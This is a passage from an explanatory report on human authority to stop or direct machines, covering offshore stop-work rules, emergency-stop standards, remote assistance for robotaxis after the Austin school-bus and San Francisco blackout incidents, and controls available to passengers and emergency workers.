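The rig had an emergency disconnect system, which was supposed to seal the well and release the rig so it could move away. But it wasn't clear who could order its use. An installation manager commanded the rig while it was attached to the well, and the captain commanded it while it was travelling or in an emergency. After the explosions, the rig was both attached to the well and in an emergency.

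US Coast Guard investigators found that command did not pass to the captain immediately, and that he asked the installation manager for permission to disconnect the rig. They thought this confusion over command might have affected the decision to disconnect. But a quicker decision might not have saved the rig. When the crew activated the disconnect system, it failed to release the rig, probably because the explosions had already damaged the system's connections to the equipment on the seabed.

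The crew had a better chance to stop several hours earlier, when they tested whether the well was sealed. The pressure readings indicated that it wasn't, but the people running the test convinced themselves that it was, so they saw no reason to use their permission to stop.

The threshold model explains less here than on Tartan and Claymore. People on the rig could have died in an accident, so they had a much stronger personal reason to stop.

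### Stop-work authority

Many companies now give all their workers "stop-work authority", the right to halt a job without punishment if they see a serious danger, whatever their rank. US regulators made this authority compulsory for offshore oil and gas companies in a rule adopted in 2013. Under the rule, the person in charge must make sure the work stops in an orderly and safe way, and work can resume only when the person with ultimate authority on site decides that the danger has passed.

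The policy is meant to make operators more willing to call a stop by removing the punishment for a needless one. They also no longer have to find the right person and ask permission, which caused delays on Deepwater Horizon.

There is little good evidence on how often people use this authority when they should. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the rig's owner, Transocean, told its workers to interrupt unsafe jobs. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster reported that, in a survey a few weeks before it, 46 per cent of the crew members questioned felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey was about reporting problems and about other people's fears, so it can't show how many of the crew would have stopped a job themselves. It does suggest that a written promise was not enough to reassure everyone.

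Companies can count how often workers stop a job, but the number is hard to interpret. A site with no stops in a year may be very safe, or its workers may be afraid to speak up. A better test would be to stage a harmless but convincing fault, then record who stops the job, how long they take and how their supervisor reacts.

Giving everyone the authority to stop a job helps most if people decide independently. If five workers notice a danger and each has a 30 per cent chance of stopping the job, the chance that at least one will do so is 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵). But workers on the same shift usually share a boss and a production target. If all five wait for the boss to react, the chance that any of them will stop the job may be little higher than it would be with one worker.

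### How engineers build a stop

Rules for robots usually require that people be able to override the robots. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into six categories. One covers what people and robots must be able to do, and includes people's ultimate authority over the system. Such a requirement can ensure that a machine has a stop control, but the type of stop determines what the machine does when someone uses it.

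Engineers distinguish three types, called stop categories.

| Stop category | What happens | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | A conveyor that can safely coast to a halt |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the motors lose power | A fast robot arm that needs its motors to slow down |
| 2 | The machine stops but the motors keep their power | A robot that has to hold a part in position |

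ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, allows only stop Categories 0 and 1. Category 2 leaves the motors powered, so a fault could set the machine moving again. The standard also requires the emergency stop to work at all times and take priority over every other function. Resetting the button alone must not restart the machine.

A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so a Category 0 stop, which immediately cuts power to its motors, can make it fall over. If a 70-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases as much energy as a 10-kilogram toolbox dropped from 5.6 metres. The robot may land on people who are close enough to worry about what it is doing.

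In a Category 1 stop, the robot could crouch or sit down before its motors lose power. But sitting down safely depends on working sensors and software, and a fault in one of these may be why someone pressed the button. Engineers can limit this risk with a separate timer that cuts the power after, say, two seconds, whether or not the robot has finished sitting down. The robot may still fall, but it can't keep moving under power indefinitely.

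How a robot stops also affects whether people are willing to press the button. An operator who expects an expensive robot to fall has one more reason to wait. If an ordinary stop button makes the robot sit down and a separate emergency button cuts the power, the operator can use the first one at the first sign of trouble, when the chance of an accident is still small. But an operator in a hurry can press the wrong button, so the two have to look different and operators need to practise with both.

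### EU rules from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from January 2027 and covers machines such as industrial robots and driverless warehouse trucks. Most must have an emergency stop that people can find and reach quickly. It must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Manufacturers can leave it out if it would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not make the machine stop any sooner.

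The regulation also requires autonomous mobile machines to have, where relevant, a "supervisory function" that lets an operator receive information remotely, stop and restart the machine, or send it to a safe position. The function must warn the operator about dangerous situations that need intervention, and the machine must not be able to run when the function is switched off. It must always be possible to correct machines whose behaviour changes as they learn, to keep them safe.

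These rules require both a stop button and the information an operator needs to decide when to press it. But they set no general limit on how long the operator may take to respond, and they don't protect an operator from a manager who is angry about a needless stop. A company that buys a compliant machine still has to decide how to treat people who stop it needlessly.

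## How much control does a remote human have?

A driverless taxi's remote operator may be in another state or on another continent, and may first see the car when it sends a request for help. The operator's options at that point depend on the arrangement the company has chosen.

| Arrangement | What the remote person does | Who or what drives |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watches vehicles and looks for trouble | The software |
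| Remote assistance | Answers a question or suggests a path | The software, which may refuse |
| Remote driving | Steers, brakes or accelerates | The remote person |

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their staff assist or control vehicles remotely. Aurora's remote staff can only advise its driverless lorries. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the lorries act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Staff at Zoox, a robotaxi company, monitor the fleet and advise a car when it requests help. Waymo, which has more than 3,000 robotaxis, told Markey that its agents don't watch cars between requests. Tesla's staff watch a queue of requests and can drive a car remotely as a last resort.

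### One request, from the car to a person and back

Suppose a removal van is blocking a robotaxi's lane. Under the procedure in Motional's letter to Markey, the car stops safely, contacts an agent, describes the situation and proposes a plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the van. The car then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if nothing is in the way.

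Waymo's system sends each car's request to an available agent certified to answer that type of question. Some questions are as simple as whether the cabin is clean. After answering, the agent returns to a pool, and the next request may come from a different car. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, according to Waymo, and the car usually resolves the question itself before the agent answers. Sending the signal takes little of that time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds and about 70 metres in five seconds, so an agent can't prevent a sudden collision, and Waymo doesn't expect agents to.

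Remote agents can help after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, the car braked on its own. An agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child reported minor injuries.

### Driving from a distance

Tesla's remote staff can take direct control only when a car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says in its letter that this lets staff move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

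Delay matters much more in remote driving than in remote assistance. If the video takes 300 milliseconds to arrive and the driver's command takes another 300 to get back, a car at 10 mph (16 km/h) travels 2.7 metres before it can respond to an event, even if the driver reacts instantly. At 50 km/h it would travel 8.3 metres. A low speed limit makes these delays easier to manage, although a car at walking pace can still injure someone.

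Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped beside the hard shoulder of a fast road, a remote agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. In February, Waymo said that nobody had used the tool outside training.

### What the companies would not disclose

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the seven companies' replies. Every company refused to disclose how often people help its vehicles, so outsiders cannot tell whether a car needs advice once a month or several times an hour.

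Waymo argued that people would learn little about its software from the number of requests, because the cars resolve most of them alone. That is a good reason to also publish the number of requests in which an agent's answer changed what the car did. Markey had also asked what proportion of requests these were, and Waymo called the information a trade secret.

Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and 6 per cent by 2026. Its software has probably got better at driving around such obstacles. But these figures are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether the total has gone up or down.

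The companies were more open about delays, though two of them gave no figures.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US agents | 150 ms | Not stated |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not stated |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not stated | Not stated |

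Markey's office treats the spread as a sign that each company has set its own safety threshold, and cites a 2019 study suggesting that 300 milliseconds of delay can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that no research has found an equivalent limit for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second is unlikely to matter much when a stopped car is waiting several seconds for advice. It could matter if the agent approves a path that has become blocked since the video left the car, and the car fails to detect the obstruction.

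Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with agents overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, and they must hold a Philippine driving licence but do not need an American one. Markey's office objects that traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in local road rules and that a team in the United States handles the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions.

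Waymo told Markey that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time. That is about one agent for every 43 of its 3,000 vehicles, although not all of them are on the road at once. The company still treated its operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential.

### The car that asked about a school bus

Waymo's main assurance is that its cars can reject bad advice. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, that tests this claim.

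At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop signs extended from its side. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first, and three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

A Waymo sent a remote agent a question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and the agent answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind the Waymo followed, but nobody was hurt.

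Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain the mistake. A delay of a fraction of a second also seems unlikely to explain it, because the bus was displaying its signals throughout.

#### Why the car accepted the answer

A car that can reject a remote human's advice may still fail to detect that the advice is wrong. It can check a suggested path against its sensors and reject one that would hit a cyclist. But when the car has requested help because its software was uncertain, the answer is much harder for it to check.

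Suppose the car thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the bus's signals are on, and expects agents to be wrong 2 per cent of the time. After hearing "No", it should revise that chance to

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) ≈ 7.5%

If agents are wrong 20 per cent of the time in confusing scenes, the chance stays as high as 50 per cent. A company that measures its agents' accuracy on easy requests will therefore trust their answers too much on hard ones.

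Even 7.5 per cent is a high chance of driving past boarding children when the car could wait a little longer instead. The software could have treated the agent's answer as probably correct and still kept the car where it was. Waymo has not published how much weight its software gives an agent's answer, so these figures only illustrate the problem. But a car that never acts on a "No" might wait indefinitely behind an empty bus with a broken stop arm.

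#### Why the agent may have said "No"

The NTSB has not explained the agent's answer, so what follows is inference. The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. An agent unsure of either might have answered "No" to mean "not that I can see". Two separate questions, each with a "can't tell" option, would have avoided this. The car could then have stayed put unless it got a clear "No".

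The agent may also have had a poor view. Cars in the lane beside the bus passed between it and the Waymo and could have briefly hidden the stop arms. Flashing lights can appear to be off to someone who glances at a video between flashes.

Other drivers' behaviour was misleading too. Four cars had passed the bus by the time the agent answered, which might have suggested to an agent in Michigan that there was no reason to stop. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's request for help, although the NTSB gives only the order of events. If the cars did prompt it, the same misleading evidence could have affected both the Waymo and the agent who was supposed to correct it.

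Time pressure is another possibility. Waymo judges its agents on how quickly and accurately they handle requests. A few more seconds of looking would probably have been enough to see the lights flash.

#### Earlier and later incidents

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo linked 12 school-bus citations from the autumn of 2025 to a fault in software released that August. The software sometimes classed a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo did not mention remote agents in its explanation. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

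The January incident came after that update, as did others, including one on 25 March described in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 9 November NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened since the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). It is unclear how many of those cars had consulted an agent first.

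Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The company also believes its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, who had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. There are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would need the rate of violations per encounter with a bus. The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so its conclusions may not appear until early 2027.

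### When every car asks at once

Unlike a wrong answer, which affects one car, a shortage of agents can affect hundreds. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the outage caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog and delayed the answers.

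Some cars waited for those answers in intersections. Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. A company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stalled more than once. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

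#### How a queue forms

A company with 70 agents who each take 30 seconds per request can handle 140 requests a minute. If its 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, for unrelated reasons, about 50 requests arrive per minute. That number will rarely exceed 75 by chance, so the company appears to have plenty of spare capacity.

Now suppose that a single event makes every car ask after ten minutes of driving. At first 300 requests arrive each minute and the queue grows by 160 a minute. It eventually stops growing because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. The balance comes when 1,400 cars are driving, since they produce exactly the 140 requests a minute that the agents can clear. The other 1,600 are stuck, for an average of

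1,600 / 140 ≈ 11 minutes

Each time a remote human answers a car's request for help, the car drives for ten minutes and then gets stuck again. Engineers use the term "correlated demand" for requests that have a common cause. This resembles what happens when a heatwave leads thousands of households to override their thermostats at once. Staffing for the average day doesn't help much with this kind of demand.

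But only about 800 cars were in the blackout area. If the other 2,200 kept sending one request an hour, each of those 800 would have had to send one about every eight minutes to overload the agents.

Waymo's own figures cast doubt even on that. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. If every crossing had produced a request, and the requests had come evenly between noon and 11 p.m., agents would have received about 11 a minute. Six agents spending 30 seconds on each request could have handled that.

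Something else must have made the problem worse. Many requests may have arrived within a short period, or a car may have asked several times at one intersection. Gridlock would have caused requests unrelated to traffic lights. Agents may also have taken far longer than 30 seconds to answer. If each answer took six minutes, 70 agents could clear only about 12 requests a minute. Waymo gave the figure of 70 in February, and fewer agents may have been available in December.

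#### Other explanations

The power cut also hit mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). That could have slowed or cut the link to remote agents just when more cars needed it. Waymo has not said that this happened.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that robotaxi companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Some of the stalled Waymos were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive then wastes time, because a blocked car can't follow advice to move until the one ahead has gone. An agent who could see the whole street would know which car to help first.

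Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate because the software determined when the cars signaled for help and where they waited for it.

Smith also questions whether such cars should count as Level 4, which requires a system to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. He thinks Level 3 is arguably the better description if a car pauses in a traffic lane until someone answers, in a way a human driver would not.

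#### What Waymo changed

Waymo has given its cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. At a city hearing in March 2026, it also described better training for the staff who answer its emergency hotline and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. According to SFCTA, Waymo would not say when it would have enough capacity to ensure faster responses, or give the ratio of agents to cars.

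Reducing the number of questions is probably the most effective of these changes, because it works however many cars are on the road. But it removes a human check from intersections where other drivers may be behaving unpredictably. Waymo introduced the check as a precaution early in its deployment. Whether Waymo can safely drop it depends on how often an agent's answer prevented a mistake, which the company hasn't published.

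As another safeguard, Zoox tracks how busy its agents are and can bring in more of them or put fewer robotaxis on the road, according to its letter to Markey. Taking cars out of service works best before a queue for agents forms, since a car already stuck in an intersection needs an agent to get out.

### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Researchers who study robots have a simple formula for this, which they call fan-out. If a vehicle can run for a time *N* before it needs help, and helping it takes a time *I*, one person can look after at most

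(N + I) / I

vehicles. With ten minutes between requests and 30 seconds for each, the limit is 21. If the operator also needs 20 seconds to work out what is happening before starting to help, it drops to 13.

Those extra seconds come from a lack of situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is around the vehicle and what is likely to happen next. The control-room operators Bainbridge described came in early to learn what the plant was doing. A remote agent has to work out the vehicle's situation from video for each new request, and may never have seen the street before.

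In experiments with simulated military drones, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that the number of drones one person could manage fell by up to 67 per cent when they included the time drones spent waiting for the operator. Most of the waiting occurred because operators had lost situation awareness. Even when the drones were so automated that people mainly handled exceptions, the number fell by 36 per cent.

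Drones on a military mission differ from taxis in a city, so these percentages don't transfer directly. But the formula has the same weakness in both cases, because it assumes that vehicles' requests for help don't overlap, and in San Francisco they did. A company that ran 21 cars per agent would have no spare capacity even on an ordinary day.

### German cars and autonomous ships

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas if each has a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the automated driving at any time and approve manoeuvres. One supervisor may look after several vehicles and doesn't have to watch them constantly.

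If a driverless car in Germany can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must first put itself in a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The car must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people, and must stop safely if it loses its radio connection.

The supervisor therefore approves an action instead of supplying a fact. In Austin, an agent asked to approve "drive past this stopped bus" might have looked more carefully than one asked whether signals were active. But a German supervisor with the same view could still make the same mistake, and a car that stops safely when it loses its connection can still block a street.

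The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been developing a code for autonomous ships. Its working group agreed that every such ship should have a human master (captain), who may be ashore but must be able to intervene when necessary. The IMO scheduled a voluntary version of the code for adoption in 2026 and a mandatory one for 2032.

A master ashore usually has more time to react than a robotaxi agent. At 15 knots a ship covers about 460 metres a minute, and on the open sea its crew can often see another vessel many minutes before the two come close. But a large ship takes a long time to stop and can't pull over as a car can. If the connection fails in a busy strait, the ship has to keep avoiding other vessels by itself until the connection returns.

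## What can passengers, bystanders and emergency workers make the machine do?

A passenger who feels ill in an ordinary taxi can ask the driver to stop, a pedestrian can make eye contact with the driver before crossing, and a police officer can tell the driver to reverse out of the way. A robotaxi has no driver, so these people have to use the controls the company has installed, hope that the software recognizes a gesture, or contact staff who may be in another state.

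A request works only if the software or a member of staff accepts it. People can also force a response from the car by physically limiting what it can do, for example by standing in front of it.

| Group | What they can request | What they can compel | What they must ask the company to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | A stop at the roadside | The door to open | Move a car that has stalled |
| Bystanders | Help from the company after a collision | A halt, by standing in the way | Move a car that is blocking a driveway |
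| Emergency workers | That the car pull over for a siren or follow hand signals | A shutdown, by cutting a cable | Let them drive the car, or keep other cars away |

### Stop buttons and door levers

Tesla's Cybercab, which recently began carrying passengers in parts of Austin, Texas, has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), a rider who wants to get out early can touch Pull Over on the screen, use the phone app, or press a STOP button between the ceiling lights. Each of these, even the STOP button, signals the car to stop at the side of the road as soon as it safely can, rather than stop where it is. This may take longer on a highway.

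To stop faster, the rider has to pull the door lever all the way up, which opens the door mechanically. The car should then stop in its lane, although at high speed it may pull over instead. A light pull doesn't end the ride. Like the F-16's ground-collision system, the Cybercab distinguishes deliberate commands from accidental ones partly by how hard the person pulls. But few riders will have read the guide, and a frightened one is likely to reach for the button marked STOP.

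The lever opens the door without the software, but the software still applies the brakes. If the car doesn't respond to either the button or the lever, the guide lists no other way for the rider to stop it.

Waymo's riders can choose "Pull over" or "Support" on a screen or in the app, according to Waymo's *In-car features*. They can also ask Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to pull over. Android Authority notes that Gemini can't control the car's movement, so it presumably passes the request on. Waymo's cars have had steering wheels and pedals, but Waymo has told riders not to touch them, even after an unexpected stop.

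These designs let the rider decide whether to stop, but the software decides where. That makes sense when the problem is inside the car, such as an illness, because a rider who hasn't been watching the road can't easily tell where it is safe to stop, but it makes less sense when the rider wants to stop because the car is driving badly, since the same software chooses where to stop.

Robotaxi companies don't publish statistics on emergencies during rides, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders" (2026), so it is hard to tell how often riders need these controls. A company could at least test whether people can use them by asking first-time riders on a closed track to stop the car immediately, then recording what they press and how long the car takes to stop.

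### When stopping doesn't help

Sometimes a rider needs the car to keep moving. In one incident, two men kept standing in front of a Waymo while the woman inside told them to move. A taxi driver could have reversed or driven around them. When asked about such incidents, Waymo told Jalopnik that riders could call 911 through the app, speak to support staff, change their destination or have the car pull over (*Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*). Changing the destination doesn't help while someone is blocking the car, and pulling over could make things worse.

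The company can also end a ride that the passenger wants to continue. Benzinga's *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short* describes a passenger whose car stopped early because Waymo had learned of a planned protest. Waymo suggested he take an Uber or Lyft and refunded the fare, but he had to walk back to his hotel with his wife, who struggles to walk long distances.

#### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction". One passenger saw an on-screen message saying that staff would arrive in five minutes, according to the Associated Press (2026). When nobody came, the passenger pressed an SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone.

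During Baidu's robotaxi outage in Wuhan, the doors opened, but some cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Some passengers were afraid to get out and called the police. Nobody was hurt, but Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites local reports that people spent nearly two hours inside.

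These riders needed someone to move the car to the side of the road or stop the traffic so they could walk away, and a stop button would not have helped with either. The SOS button connected them to a person who apparently could do neither quickly. With 100 cars stranded at once, as in San Francisco's blackout, staff could not get to everyone.

A car could let its riders drive it slowly to the roadside. The Cybercab has a hidden on-screen joystick for emergencies, but two enthusiasts who found it couldn't make the car move, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*. Tesla has good reason to keep the joystick locked, since an untrained rider steering across a fast road with a touchscreen could crash.

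A few weeks after the outage, China suspended new permits for autonomous driving. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). The suspension stopped the number of people at risk of being stranded by another failure from growing, but it did not help riders in cars already on the road.

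### Sleeping riders

A sleeping passenger can't ask for anything. When Ditto Kasendar was asleep in a Waymo in Los Angeles, a remote assistant tried to wake him through the car's speakers and then called 911. Firefighters opened the door and woke him nearly an hour after his six-minute ride had ended.

Austin's emergency services recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there. If the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3 per cent of the calls end with a trip to hospital. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025.

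A taxi driver would settle most of these cases by shaking the passenger's shoulder. A remote assistant can only talk and look through a camera, so calling for help is reasonable when neither works. If each call costs the city $1,000, finding one passenger who needs a hospital costs about $33,000. That is money well spent if the passenger would otherwise have died, but not if most of the three who needed a hospital were just very drunk. The crew also can't help anyone else while it responds to the call.

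On an oil platform, the person who stops production may have to answer for the cost. A robotaxi company, by contrast, can call 911 without paying for the ambulance, so it has little reason to look for a cheaper way to check on people. Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who criticised Waymo's stalled cars, told Bloomberg that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving in this way. Companies could send their own staff to wake passengers who are visibly breathing, and call an ambulance only for the rest.

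### Cars that drive into emergencies

Emergency workers have more authority over traffic than passengers or pedestrians do, but a robotaxi may not recognise it. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

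The letter rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failures a "functional insufficiency". It told developers to focus on fixing the problem, announced meetings with them by the end of the month, and threatened enforcement against those who did not address significant safety concerns. But it gave no count of incidents and set no standard for cars to meet. NHTSA said in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it had started work on performance standards and new safety guidance.

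Gioino describes several incidents from the months before the letter. In December 2025 a Waymo drove into a crime scene in Los Angeles and couldn't follow an officer's directions to leave. In March another blocked ambulances in Austin while police were dealing with a gunman. A human driver who has never seen a crime scene can understand an officer who points and shouts, but software has to recognise that this person, unlike others waving at the roadside, has the authority to give orders, and then work out what the gesture means.

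Emergency workers have also had to move stalled cars themselves. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's emergency management department, complained at a March hearing on the blackout that workers were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis.

#### Rules in Texas and California

A Texas law, Senate Bill 2807, has required commercial operators of driverless vehicles to get state authorisation since 28 May 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Just Certified Its Robotaxi as Level 4 Autonomous* (2026). The conditions listed in the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) include filing a plan that explains how emergency workers should deal with the company's vehicles, and ensuring that each vehicle records data investigators can retrieve after a collision. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after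 emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new rules to robotaxis that had blocked emergency workers.

Companies can file plans that differ from one another. In February, the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 plans from 16 companies. Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in Arizona, told Bloomberg that he wants one standard method for immobilising a car, opening its doors and reaching the company. He said firefighters on a four-minute drive to an emergency aren't going to look up which company's car is involved.

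Researchers have written a general guide for emergency workers and another for recognising automated vehicles, as Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Identification of Needs and Strategies for First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* explains. Better instructions can help workers find the right procedure faster, but the off switch will still be in different places on different cars.

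California has concentrated on keeping cars away from emergencies. From July 2026, its Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, lets emergency officials send companies an electronic order to clear an area. A company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

Tesla accepts similar requests by telephone, according to its *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), which covers its Model Y robotaxis. The caller must give a name, agency, badge or identification number, phone number and reason, along with the closure's latitude and longitude. Tesla then blocks its service within 1,000 feet (305 metres) for about an hour, unless the caller asks for longer.

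A car travelling at 40 km/h covers 305 metres in about 27 seconds, so one just outside the boundary when an officer requests the closure can reach the scene well within the two minutes California allows. Closure orders can keep more robotaxis from arriving over the next hour, but the nearest cars still have to detect the emergency themselves.

### How to immobilise a Cybercab

A police officer can stop one of Tesla's Model Y robotaxis by driving behind it with lights and siren on. The car should pull over, park and switch off its self-driving mode. Its hazard lights then flash at about twice the normal speed. Officers have to be able to tell the two speeds apart, because normal flashing can mean the car is picking up a passenger and may drive away.

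Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) sets out four steps for making a Cybercab stay where it is:

1. Ask Tesla to immobilise the car, by phone or through the speakers on its door pillars.
2. Block it in front, behind and at the sides, where its cameras can see the obstacles.
3. Chock the wheels, because the car moves quietly and may seem to be switched off.
4. Open a door or unbuckle a passenger's seat belt, which should make the car park, and keep the door open so that it can't set off again.

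The guide tells emergency workers who can't reach Tesla to block the car in before touching it. Even after the fourth step, it tells them to wait for a Tesla representative to confirm that self-driving is off before they do anything significant to the vehicle.

To disable the car completely, emergency workers can cut a cable called the First Responder Loop, which disconnects the high-voltage battery from the motor. The main loop is under the bonnet. According to the guide, they should ask Tesla to open the bonnet if the car has power. If Tesla can't do so remotely, it sends a team. If the car has lost power, they can release the bonnet with an external 48-volt supply, but not a 12-volt one. They can also cut a second loop from inside the cabin, behind the trim next to the right-hand seat.

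This shutdown is one of the few things a person can force a Cybercab to do, but the easiest way to do it is through Tesla. If firefighters also cut the low-voltage power, they lose the speakers and microphones that connect them to Tesla, so they need a phone to reach the company.

#### Moving the car out of the way

A firefighter may care more about getting the car out of the road than switching it off. Tesla can try to move it remotely. Otherwise, according to Tesla, emergency workers can ask for control if they are in uniform and ready to show identification to a camera on the door pillar. As a last resort, they can put the car in neutral and push it, perhaps turning the front wheels by hand, according to Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs*.

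Firefighters disagree about how much this matters. Chemello (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem*, reports an Austin fire captain's concern that the touchscreen may not respond to gloved, sweaty or dirty hands, or may stop working if the car is damaged. Tesla's guide says the screen may have no power after a collision. Wilkins (2026), in *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab*, reports that Texas firefighters have asked federal regulators to require a steering wheel in self-driving cars.

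Tesla's training for the Austin Fire Department included sawing through the door hinges. Andre Jordan, a division chief there, told FOX 7 Austin that he did not expect driverless cars to be a particular public safety concern, because there are relatively few of them and the companies are paying close attention (*Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches*). The first reason will weaken if the fleets grow. Jordan was less sure how the cars would cope with floods.

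### People who block cars on purpose

Bystanders have few official ways to influence a robotaxi. After a collision with a Waymo, they can scan a code on the driver's door or contact support staff, according to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*. They have much more physical power over the car, because one that reliably avoids hitting people will stop for anyone who steps in front of it.

Some people have used that caution against the cars. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, demonstrators smashed and burned at least six Waymos, and the company suspended its service downtown. A prankster also used the controls meant for customers to send about fifty Waymos into a dead-end street, causing a jam, according to iDNES.cz's *Taxi bez řidiče přinášejí nové starosti. Spící cestující musí řešit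 záchranné složky*.

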